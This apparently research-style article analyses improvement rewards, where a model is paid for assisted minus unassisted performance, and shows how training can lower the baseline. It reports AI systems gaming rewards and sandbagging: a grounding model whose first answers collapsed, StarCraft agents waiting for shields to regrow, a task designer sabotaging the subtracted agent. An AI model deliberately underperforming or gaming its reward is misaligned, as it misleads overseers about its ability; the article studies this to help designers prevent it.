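# Can a model lower its own baseline when it is rewarded for beating it?

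## What it means to pay a model for beating its own performance

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. A scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. With a language model, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right. Some training methods instead reward the model's performance with a certain kind of help minus its performance without that help. The help might be a second attempt at the question, room to reason before answering, or a tool such as a program that enlarges part of an image.

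A model's unassisted performance is its score without the help, and its assisted performance is its score with the help. An improvement reward is equal or proportional to assisted performance minus some baseline. In many methods that use such a reward, the baseline is self-referential, meaning it comes from the model being trained. The same network parameters (shared weights) then produce both numbers in the subtraction. Could training increase the reward by lowering the baseline instead of raising assisted performance?

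When a model is rewarded for the gap between its assisted and solo scores, lowering the solo score can increase the reward. Suppose a model scores 0.6 alone and 0.8 with help, for a reward of 0.2. If it learns to use the help better and reaches 0.9, the reward rises to 0.3. But if its solo score falls to 0.1 while its assisted score stays at 0.8, the reward rises to 0.7 with no gain in ability. From the same starting point, perfect assisted answers alone would raise the reward to only 0.4, while a solo score of zero alone would raise it to 0.8.

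### Why anyone would subtract

Rewarding only the assisted score gives full credit for questions the model could have answered without help, so a tool call that merely precedes a right answer is encouraged as much as one that made the answer possible. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to write code that crops or enlarges pictures. It prompts the model for a quick answer just before each tool call and another after it. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, and the call's value is the second score minus the first. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one therefore gets +2, one that does the reverse gets −2, and one that changes nothing gets 0, however easy the question was.

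Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two vision-language models with access to a crop-and-zoom tool, rewarding only correct final answers. They tested copies saved during training both with and without the tool. By their measure, more than 70 per cent of the learning showed up without the tool. Anyone who looked only at the scores with the tool would have credited it with gains that had little to do with it.

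Their figures also show how differently the two kinds of reward score a model. Across six benchmarks, Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained on the tool, averaged 53.0 per cent alone and 61.2 with the tool. The older Qwen2.5-VL averaged 48.4 alone and 42.2 with it. A reward for accuracy is positive for both models, while a reward for improvement is 8.2 points for Qwen3-VL and minus 6.2 for Qwen2.5-VL. The improvement reward is therefore more useful for teaching a model when a tool is worth using.

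### How a reward changes a language model

A policy is the trained model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training shifts those probabilities. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the methods in common use, called policy-gradient methods, to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the situation (the prompt and any text so far), a for the model's output, and πθ(a | s) for the probability the model gave that output. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the output more likely. Ψ is a score for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

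Ψ usually starts from the return, which is the sum of the rewards credited to an action. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With language models γ is normally 1, so a reward at the end of a text counts in full for the words at its beginning. If the model is rewarded at the end for improving on its first attempt, that reward therefore also counts in full for the words of the first attempt.

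A popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses the group-relative advantage as Ψ. This advantage is the sample's reward minus the group's average reward. Most versions then divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues note in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in the output. If an output contains a first answer and a final answer, both therefore receive the same advantage.

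Here are four imaginary samples for one prompt. The reward is the final score minus the first score, and the example omits the division by the standard deviation.

| Sample | First answer | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

All four final answers are equally good, but the update makes only sample C more likely, and C has by far the worst first answer. Sample D has the best first answer, and the update reduces its likelihood the most. Over thousands of prompts, the policy would drift toward bad first answers unless something else in the reward counteracted this.

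### Two things called a baseline

GRPO subtracted 0.3, the group's average reward, from each reward in the table. That number is a variance baseline: it sits inside the learning rule and reduces noise without changing what the training maximises. Lambert's textbook gives the reason why it does no harm. For any number b(s) that depends on the situation but not on the output, the average of b(s) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s) over the policy's own outputs is zero. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so no update can make all of them more likely at once, and equal pushes cancel. (A group average includes the sample's own reward, which bends the condition slightly. Subtracting the average of the other samples satisfies it exactly, and with K samples the two versions differ only by a factor of K/(K − 1).)

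The first answer's score is a different kind of baseline because it is part of the reward. It depends on what the model wrote, so a policy that writes worse first answers receives more reward.

The same subtraction can work in either way, depending on which tokens get the credit. When the model begins its final answer, the first answer is already fixed text and belongs to the situation s. Subtracting the first answer's score from the credit for the final answer's tokens therefore changes nothing on average, as with a variance baseline. But when the first answer's own tokens get the credit, the subtracted score depends on the action, so the subtraction gives the model an incentive to do badly on the first answer.

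So a reward formula can contain an incentive that the learning rule never passes on to the model. Pavlenko and colleagues propose a method that splits an output into blocks, gives each block its own advantage, and applies that advantage only to the tokens in the block. They mainly wanted to keep a reward for well-calibrated confidence from disturbing the mathematical solution that comes before the confidence estimate, though they also tried the method on problems with two attempts. Under such a rule, a gap reward attached to the second attempt would not apply to the first attempt's tokens. The drawback is that the first attempt also gets no credit for setting up a good second one.

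### When the incentive points downward

Many designs reward the first answer directly as well as rewarding the gap. Write q₁ and q₂ for the quality of the first and second answers, w for the weight on the first answer and a for the weight on the gap. These terms contribute

w·q₁ + a·(q₂ − q₁)

to the return credited to the first answer. If q₂ stays the same, each extra unit of first-answer quality changes that return by w − a.

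With w = 0.5 and a = 1, if the first answer drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the model loses 0.25 in direct reward and gains 0.5 through the gap. At w = a the two effects cancel, so the quality of the first answer makes no difference to the reward. The model has an incentive to get the first answer right only when w is larger than a. A separate reward for the final answer doesn't change this, however large it is, because the model receives the same amount after a good or a bad first answer as long as q₂ stays the same.

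In practice, q₂ often changes with q₁, since a model that revises its work usually benefits from a good start. Suppose that each unit of q₁ adds s units to q₂, and that the final answer is also rewarded directly, with weight v. The slope then becomes w − a + s(a + v). With w = 0 and a = v = 1, it is positive when s exceeds one half. If the model can ignore its first answer and start afresh, s is near zero and w − a approximates the slope well.

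The slope also depends on how the gap reward is designed. If the reward arrives one step after the first answer and the designer discounts it, its effective weight is γa, and with γ = 0 the incentive to lower the first answer disappears. Designers also sometimes cut the gap reward off at zero, so that a second answer worse than the first isn't penalized. The slope is then w − a only where the second answer beats the first.

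### How the baseline could fall

A model can lower its baseline most directly when the baseline answer is a trained output that receives credit for the gap between it and the final answer, as in the table. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) had one network write a first and a final answer in a single output. The first answers collapsed under a test version of their reward.

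Training can also lower the baseline through shared weights. Even if the baseline comes from a separate run and the update ignores the unassisted answers, training on the assisted answers can change the quality of the unassisted ones, because the same weights produce both. The update doesn't reward a worse baseline in this case, so a fall would be a side effect, and the baseline could just as well rise.

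Ma and colleagues saw unassisted accuracy rise in both of their models, and control runs without any tool ended within about one percentage point of the same unassisted score. In Qwen3-VL, unassisted accuracy rose faster than assisted accuracy, so the gap shrank even though both improved. An improvement reward would have fallen as a result. Their training rewarded correct answers rather than the gap, so the study shows how closely the two performances can move together, but not what happens when training rewards the gap itself.

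The remaining way for a model to lower its baseline is to alter the measurement or deliberately do badly on it. Such worries predate language models that could act on them. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and so creates messes to clean, and a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, distinguished reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes it. Creating messes to clean is gaming, as is giving a poor first answer to earn credit for improving on it, while editing the file that holds the baseline score would be tampering.

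Deliberate failure is harder to classify, because a model that recognises a baseline test and answers badly corrupts the input to the scoring software without changing the software itself. Unlike the credit route, deliberate failure requires the model to recognise the test and connect a low score on it with a higher reward later.

Sandbagging is performing below one's ability in a way that serves an incentive. A model can do this without a plan, although the word suggests one. Sample C in the table could have arisen by chance, but the update made it more likely because its reward was the highest in the group. Enough such updates would produce a policy that reliably gives bad first answers, whether or not anything inside the model represents the reason.

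Much simpler systems have learned comparable habits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from the researchers involved. In simulated StarCraft II battles, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grow back. The agents learned to stop attacking until the shields recovered, then damage them again.

PAIRED, a method in which one network designs practice tasks for two other agents, comes closer to the present case because the designer's reward is one agent's score minus the other's. In a robotics experiment, the designer could disturb the agents' movements. It appeared to tell the two apart and to push noticeably harder on the agent whose score was subtracted, and training did not work. The researchers never established the full mechanism, and the network could have behaved this way without any plan.

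Showing that a language model planned to lower its baseline takes further evidence, such as written reasoning that mentions what the baseline is for, or low scores that appear only after someone tells the model how evaluators will use them.

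## Difference rewards and when a subtracted term can be influenced

Researchers worked out when this kind of subtraction is safe well before anyone tried it on language models. They were studying teams of learning agents that share one score. If a thousand network routers all receive the same reward for total traffic, it is hard to determine from that reward whether any one router's choices helped, because the other 999 also affect the total. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) compared this to paying employees in stock options, which works better in a small company than in a large one where nobody can see their own effect on the share price. The paper proposed rewarding each agent for the difference it makes to the shared score.

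An agent's difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had with a default action in place of the agent's own:

D = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here G is the team's score, aᵢ is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ is everyone else's actions and cᵢ is the default action. If the default is to do nothing, the subtracted term is what the team would have scored without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film.

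Suppose agent i switches from action x to action y while the others carry on as before. Its reward changes by

D(y) − D(x) = [G(y, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [G(x, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]
= G(y, a₋ᵢ) − G(x, a₋ᵢ)

The subtracted terms are the same in both brackets and cancel, so any switch that raises D raises G by the same amount. The same is true of any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

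Suppose a town has two snowploughs. Clearing Main Street is worth 10, clearing Side Street is worth 6, and clearing a street twice adds nothing. Plough 2 clears Main Street, and the default for plough 1 is to stay parked.

| Plough 1's action | Town's score | Score with plough 1 parked | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Clear Main Street | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Clear Side Street | 16 | 10 | 6 |

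A shared reward would give plough 1 ten points for repeating plough 2's work. The difference reward gives it nothing for that and six points for the useful job.

Now suppose one controller drives both ploughs and receives only plough 1's difference reward. While plough 2 clears Main Street, the controller can get at most 6. If it parks plough 2, the subtracted term falls from 10 to 0 and plough 1 can clear Main Street for a reward of 10, but the town's score drops from 16 to 10. The two-line proof covers only changes to plough 1's action, and this controller also changed plough 2's.

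A model that writes both the unassisted and the assisted answer could be in the controller's position, but sharing a network doesn't by itself put it there. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained eight simulated firefighting agents that shared one network. The simulator replayed each step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting, and that agent was rewarded for the burning its work had prevented. The final burn score, where lower is better, was 20.9 per cent with difference rewards and 26.6 per cent with a shared reward, and difference rewards did better in all eight paired runs. Each agent's reward adjusted the probabilities of that agent's own actions, so the network was not rewarded for making a teammate do worse.

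### A baseline made from the agent's own policy

A good default action can be hard to choose. Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility avoids the choice by subtracting the score the team could expect if the agent acted at random according to its own policy:

AU = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · G(b, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over every action b the agent could have taken, weighted by the probability πᵢ(b) that the agent takes it. This baseline is self-referential and moves as the agent learns. Suppose plough 1 stays parked with probability 0.2, clears Main Street with probability 0.5 and clears Side Street with probability 0.3. The expected score is 11.8, so clearing Side Street earns 4.2. Once the plough has learned to clear Side Street nine times out of ten and Main Street otherwise, the expected score is 15.4, and clearing Side Street earns 0.6.

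The definition of aristocrat utility is circular. The utility depends on the agent's policy, so when the agent changes its policy to maximise the utility, the utility changes too. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem. They usually avoided it by fixing a default in advance, as close as possible to the agent's average action.

The circularity has a limited effect on the comparison between actions. Clearing Side Street scores 6 points more than clearing Main Street both before and after the plough learns. But a learner that keeps a running estimate of each action's value will mix numbers measured against different baselines.

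Aristocrat utility is also useless as a goal by itself. Its average over the agent's own actions is the expected score minus the same expected score, which is zero for every policy. A plough that always stays parked averages zero, as does one that always picks the best street. An agent can still learn from aristocrat utility if each update treats the subtracted average as a fixed number.

This sort of baseline is still in use. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) consider three sources for the replacement actions: random choice, a fixed reference policy, and the policy in training. A fixed reference measures improvement over that reference. They train with the policy's own actions, which measure whether a particular choice mattered compared with what the policy usually does.

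### Why a variance baseline adds nothing to the average update

Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the score in a policy-gradient update changes the average update by minus the following amount:

Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s)
= b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s)
= b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s)
= b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The second line uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π and moves b(s) outside the sum, which is allowed only because b(s) is the same for every action. The last line follows because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are.

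According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action. It may depend on the situation, other agents' actions, and the current weights.

A case with two actions shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose the policy takes the first action with probability p, and the baseline is b₁ after the first action and b₂ after the second. The sum above, taken with respect to p, is then b₁ − b₂. If b₁ is 0.6 and b₂ is 0.1, subtracting the baseline adds −0.5 to the gradient with respect to p. Training then moves the policy away from the first action because its baseline is higher, even if both actions earn the same reward.

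*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method built on the zero result. COMA trains a critic, a second network that estimates the team's return after any combination of actions. An agent's credit is the critic's estimate for the action it took, minus the average estimate over all the actions it could have taken. The average weights each action by its probability under the agent's policy and keeps the other agents' actions fixed. This has the same form as aristocrat utility, with the estimated return in place of the score.

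Foerster and colleagues accept that the circularity is a problem for methods that learn the value of each action, because the policy and the utility then depend on each other recursively. They argue that policy gradients avoid the problem because the baseline contributes zero to the expected update. Their proof establishes that this contribution stays at zero even though the baseline's expected value changes with the policy. One sentence in the paper is loosely worded on this point, saying that the baseline depends on the policy but "its expectation does not".

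Their agents also share one network, and the proof still holds. For each agent, the sum runs over that agent's actions with the other agents' actions held fixed, and it equals zero whether or not the others use the same weights.

In four combat scenarios from the game StarCraft, average win rates were 87, 81, 82 and 47 per cent with the counterfactual baseline, compared with 83, 71, 76 and 39 per cent with an ordinary baseline, the estimated value of the state. In theory neither baseline shifts the average update, so the gain should come mainly from less noise in the updates.

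The zero result doesn't protect against a bad critic, though. If the critic overrates one action relative to another, the error goes straight into the credit. Moghaddasi trained critics of this type that predicted the team's return well (R² of about 0.9), but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit he measured by replaying the fire. Agents that learned from such a critic did no better than agents with a shared reward.

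### Earlier actions can change later baselines

The proof deals with one action at a time. But a model gives its first answer before it receives the reward that subtracts that answer's score, so the effect of adding up rewards with baselines over several steps also matters.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, give each agent the discounted sum of its aristocrat-style difference rewards from the current step onward. They argue that the subtracted terms together form a harmless baseline, and their proof treats the sum of these terms as independent of the agent's current action. This independence holds for the current step's term but not for the later ones, because they depend on states that the current action helps determine.

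For example, an agent might choose between two rooms, one where every action earns 10 and one where every action earns 0, and earn nothing for the choice itself. Whichever room it enters, its next action earns what the policy earns there on average, so its difference reward is zero. Difference rewards therefore give it no reason to prefer the better room, although ordinary returns would teach it to go there. COMA avoids this problem because it subtracts a baseline only for the current action, from a critic's estimate that already includes later rewards. Castellini and colleagues nevertheless report that their method can clearly outperform others, particularly with many agents. The immediate effect of an action was probably a good enough guide in the tasks they used.

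A fixed default has a different weakness over several steps, because the agent can gain by steering toward states where the default does badly. In Moghaddasi's simulator, an agent's return adds up the burning it prevents at each step. A larger fire leaves more burning to prevent, so an agent could in principle earn more by holding back early on. The lower burn scores suggest that this incentive didn't dominate, perhaps because a fire that has grown out of control is hard to fight and because the teammates were putting it out anyway. A bad first answer similarly leaves more to improve.

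### One network on both sides of the subtraction

Let A be the assisted score and B the unassisted score, both from a model with weights θ. If the aim is to maximise the expected gap, the gradient has two parts:

∇E[A − B] = ∇E[A] − ∇E[B]

Following ∇E[A] makes assisted answers better, and following −∇E[B] makes unassisted answers worse. Whether training follows the harmful part depends on the implementation.

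Suppose the model writes an assisted answer, scored A, and an unassisted answer, scored B, in separate runs, and the update trains the tokens of both on the joint return A − B. B is independent of the sampled assisted tokens, so subtracting it affects the variance of their update but not its average, which is ∇E[A]. A is likewise independent of the unassisted tokens, so their average update is −∇E[B]. The sum is the full gradient of E[A − B], including the term that trains the model to lower its unassisted score, the baseline.

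If the update trains only the assisted tokens, −∇E[B] never appears. The average update is then the same as it would be for a plain reward on the assisted score. (Under GRPO, a baseline that is the same for every sample in a group disappears even earlier, when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.)

When both answers are in the same text, giving each its own credit, as in Pavlenko and colleagues' block method, also removes −∇E[B].

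A stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant when computing the update. It helps when the baseline is differentiable, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A score from an answer checker is already a constant, so applying a stop-gradient to it changes nothing. The harm in that case comes from training the baseline tokens on A − B.

| How the baseline enters training | Does the update contain −∇E[B]? |
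|---|---|
| Checker's score; baseline tokens trained on A − B | Yes |
| The same, with a stop-gradient on the score | Yes |
| Checker's score; separate baseline answer, tokens left out of the update | No |
| Model's own probability of the right answer, differentiated | Yes |
| The same probability with a stop-gradient | No |

A toy model shows how much the choice matters. It has three adjustable numbers: a shared skill that helps all answers, a number that affects only unassisted answers, and a number that affects only assisted answers. Each score is given by the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the shared skill plus the number for that kind of answer. The unassisted score starts at 0.6 and the assisted score at 0.8. The slope of the logistic function at a score p is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the unassisted score and 0.16 for the assisted one.

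| After one update of step size 1 | Unassisted | Assisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Full gradient of the gap | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Assisted part only | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The full gradient widens the gap much faster, mostly by lowering the unassisted score. It even reduces the shared skill, because the assisted score is closer to its ceiling and so falls less than the unassisted score when that skill drops (0.16 − 0.24 is negative). The assisted part alone raises both scores and leaves the assisted score higher than the full gradient does. In a real network, training on assisted answers could also lower the unassisted score.

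Sharing weights between a model and its baseline has worked when the update gives the model no credit for lowering the baseline. In *Fast Sequence Generation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a single network that writes all the words of a sentence at once, and treated each word position as an agent. A position's baseline was the expected sentence score over the other words it could have chosen, using the same network's probabilities. The update rewarded each position for choosing words that scored above this average, but not for making the average worse. On an English-to-German benchmark, the method beat a model with ordinary word-by-word training by 6.0 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

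### Counterfactual credit when two language models share weights

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train two language-model roles to solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker's text. The method, CCPO, bases the Thinker's reward on the joint score minus the Solver's solo score. This is an improvement reward in which the Thinker's text is the help.

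Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score doesn't bias the Thinker's update. They assume that, given the prompt and the Solver's weights, the solo score is independent of the tokens the Thinker sampled. They meet this condition by sampling the solo answers separately. In the proof, they also hold the Solver's weights fixed while the Thinker learns.

The paper gives the two roles separate weights in its formulas but doesn't say whether roles built from the same model share weights. If they do, the samples are still independent, because the weights are fixed when each update is computed and a separately sampled solo answer doesn't depend on which words the Thinker chose. The solo score therefore still adds zero to the Thinker's expected update, and the Thinker's tokens get no credit for a weaker Solver.

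However, each update to the Thinker now also changes the Solver, so the Solver can't be held fixed. The proof doesn't cover that side effect on the baseline. A separate theorem in the paper, on steady improvement when one agent learns and the others stay fixed, wouldn't apply either, and Li and colleagues already present it as an idealisation.

CCPO has another safeguard, since the Solver's own reward includes its solo score:

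Solver's reward = g · (joint score) + (1 − g) · (solo score)

Both scores are standardised. The number g lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the Thinker's average past contribution. If the Thinker has contributed nothing on average, g is 0.5. If its average contribution equals one standard deviation, g is about 0.73 at the paper's settings, and the weight on solo performance falls to 0.27. So the safeguard weakens as the gap grows, even if the gap grew because the Solver got worse on its own. The safeguard also works only if the update trains the tokens of the solo answers. If the solo score were applied only to the collaborative answer, it would just add noise, because it is sampled independently of that answer.

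Their results show no sign of a collapse. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, three trained pairs scored 61.0, 53.4 and 77.6 per cent. With the Thinker removed, the trained Solvers scored 56.4, 52.0 and 76.0, which is still higher than the full pairs scored before training (54.0, 46.2 and 74.4). Without the Solvers' solo scores from before training, we can't rule out a small decline in their solo performance. The method beat a shared reward by only 1.0 to 2.2 points on this test across four models, each trained once. In another experiment, the two roles used different models, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, so they shared no weights.

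### Paying for progress at every step

A designer can also make the incentive to lower the baseline vanish from the reward itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra reward along the way to guide it. They assign each state a potential Φ, which can be any number, for instance an estimate of how close the learner is to its goal. For each move from a state s to the next state s′, the learner then receives an extra

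γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that this addition never changes which policy is best. With γ = 1 it is easy to see why, because the extra rewards telescope:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials between the first and last states cancel. No action can change the starting potential, and the final potential is zero by the usual convention, so the total is the same whatever the learner does.

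For a model that answers twice, we can define the potential as the quality of its latest answer, starting at zero before it writes anything. We then compare a good first answer with a bad one when both lead to a final answer of quality 0.8.

| First answer | Extra reward for the first step | Extra reward for the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

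The final potential here is the final answer's quality instead of zero, so the extra rewards add up to a second reward for a good final answer. The model gains nothing by making its first answer worse. This is the case w = a in the earlier formula, where the direct reward for the first answer has the same weight as the reward for the gap.

If the designer keeps the second step's reward and drops the first, no +q₁ remains to cancel the −q₁ term, and the bad first answer leads to a higher reward. SCoRe, a method for training models to correct themselves, adds its progress bonus only to the second attempt, so the telescoping argument doesn't apply to it.

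Replacing negative progress rewards with zero also breaks the cancellation. If an answer's quality goes from 0.8 to 0.3 and back to 0.8, the progress rewards are −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel. With the cut-off they are 0 and +0.5, so the model can earn reward by damaging its work and then repairing it. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that didn't come from a potential.

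*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any change that isn't a difference in potentials may make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy will still write good first answers when only the second step earns a bonus. It may still write them if they help the second answer enough, but the designer has to check this for the task at hand.

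### Selection outside the gradient

Even when a training update passes no gradient through the baseline, the way developers choose among checkpoints can reward a low baseline. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different moments in training. Suppose one checkpoint scores 0.62 alone and 0.82 with help, and another scores 0.50 alone and 0.78 with help. Developers who choose by measured gain will select the second, because it gains 0.28 and the first gains 0.20, even though the second scores lower both alone and with help.

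The gap for Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-VL shrank as the model improved, so anyone who picked checkpoints by the gap would have favoured an earlier, weaker model.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how an outer process can bring out incentives that the inner learning rule misses. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. When an update leaves out the baseline tokens, the incentive to lower the baseline is present in the gap formula but hidden.

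Their clearest test is a repeated game that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. They set the discount factor to zero, so the update used only the immediate reward and should have taught the agent to defect. The agent did learn to defect when trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

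They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward and the inner update stayed the same, but with large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate was already receiving the benefit when scores were compared, so the selection step copied it. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common.

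Selecting learners by gain would favor low baselines in the same way. A learner that happened to get worse without help would show a larger gap and be copied more. Choosing once among finished checkpoints can only pick out a low baseline that training has already produced, but repeated rounds of copying and further training can lower the baseline a little more each time. The same applies when developers use the gap to choose a learning rate or a prompt format. They can avoid the problem by selecting on the assisted score and checking the unassisted score separately.

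Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the next learner to arrive benefited from any cooperation. In the repeated game, this brought cooperation down to near its ordinary level in most settings, though it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where the undesired behaviour was changing the audience to make its clicks easier to predict. The counterpart for an improvement reward would be to compare each learner's assisted answers with another learner's unassisted answers, so that a learner that lowered its own baseline would help a rival.

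## An image model whose first answers collapsed

The most direct evidence that a model's baseline can fall comes from a July 2026 Virginia Tech study of a model that marks parts of objects in photographs. Mehrab and colleagues trained the model to answer, criticise its answer and answer again, with extra reward when the final answer beat the first. When they trained a version without one of the safeguards in the reward, the scores of its first answers rose for a while and then fell almost to zero.

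The task is visual grounding, in which the model receives an image and a phrase such as "dog's ear" and returns a box around the thing named and a point inside it. Current vision-language models locate whole objects well but often do poorly on parts.

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. The measure is fairly strict. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half share half a box and cover one and a half, so their IoU is only one third.

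### Two answers in one output

The model writes everything in a single output. It decides whether the phrase names an object or a part, and for a part it first draws a box around the whole object (the dog before the ear). Then it gives its first answer and writes a short criticism, which must end with a verdict on whether the answer needs adjusting. If the verdict is no, the final answer must repeat the first exactly. Otherwise at least one box or point must change.

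Mehrab and colleagues used GRPO to train all the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model for up to 1,300 steps. Each step used 16 prompts and four sampled outputs per prompt. The training data consisted of about 7,000 general examples and 1,200 images with labelled parts. A small penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

Both answers are part of one output, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, and the tokens of the first answer get credit for any improvement bonus.

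### What the reward paid for

Some components of the reward check the form of the output, such as whether it follows the template. Three others score location: the IoU, how close the box's coordinates are to the true ones, and how close the point is. The reward applies these three to both the first and final answers. IoU has a weight of 2, and every other component has a weight of 1.

The improvement reward comes on top. Write q₁ for the IoU of the first answer, q₂ for the IoU of the final answer, and e for the IoU that a separate model, SAM3, achieved on the same query before training began. The improvement reward for IoU is

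max(0, 2q₂ − max(2q₁, 2e))

To earn the improvement reward, the final answer has to beat both the model's own first answer and an external baseline, SAM3's answer. Where SAM3 found nothing, e is zero and the final answer only has to beat the model's first. If the final answer is worse than the first, the model loses 2q₁ − 2q₂. The coordinate and point scores also have improvement rewards, but those use no external baseline.

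Mehrab and colleagues divide the total by the highest score possible without the improvement reward, which with their weights is 14 for a part and 12 for a whole object. The divisor is the same for all four outputs for a prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking, and the sums below omit it.

### The collapse

To check the design, Mehrab and colleagues trained a variant without SAM3's score, leaving an improvement reward of max(0, 2q₂ − 2q₁). The IoU of its first answers rose early in training, then collapsed toward zero. They report that the quality of first answers stayed stable with the full reward.

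The early rise may have come simply from the model learning the output template. Before training, it followed the template only 52.7 per cent of the time on InstructPart, a test set of object parts, and malformed outputs scored zero. Producing fewer of them would have raised the average IoU even if the model had become no better at finding anything.

Mehrab and colleagues attribute the collapse to "deliberately poor first predictions" that enlarge the margin for improvement. They didn't test for intent, though, so the curves show sandbagging only as a learned tendency. The evidence is also thin, consisting of training curves for one ablated variant, without a table. We don't know how often repeat runs would end the same way.

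### How much a bad first answer was worth

The published formulas are enough to calculate the incentive, although Mehrab and colleagues don't do so themselves. But their appendix doesn't make clear which reward the ablated variant used. The formula they give for it removes only the external baseline. However, they introduce the experiment as a test of whether the external baseline and the first answer's own IoU reward were both necessary, so they may have removed both.

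Suppose the final answer has an IoU of 0.7 whatever the first answer was. If the first answer kept its own reward, the IoU terms add up as follows:

First IoU 0.6: 1.2 + 1.4 + 0.2 = 2.8
First IoU 0.1: 0.2 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.8

The model loses 1.0 in direct reward for the worse first answer and gains 1.0 through the improvement reward. If the ablation also removed the first answer's own reward, only the gain remains:

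First IoU 0.6: 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6
First IoU 0.1: 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6

The table extends the calculation to other first answers and to the full reward, with an external baseline of 0.5. Mehrab and colleagues didn't propose the combination in the last row.

| Calculated reward from the IoU terms, final IoU 0.7 | First IoU 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
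| No external baseline | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| No external baseline, no reward for the first answer | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| External baseline, no reward for the first answer | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

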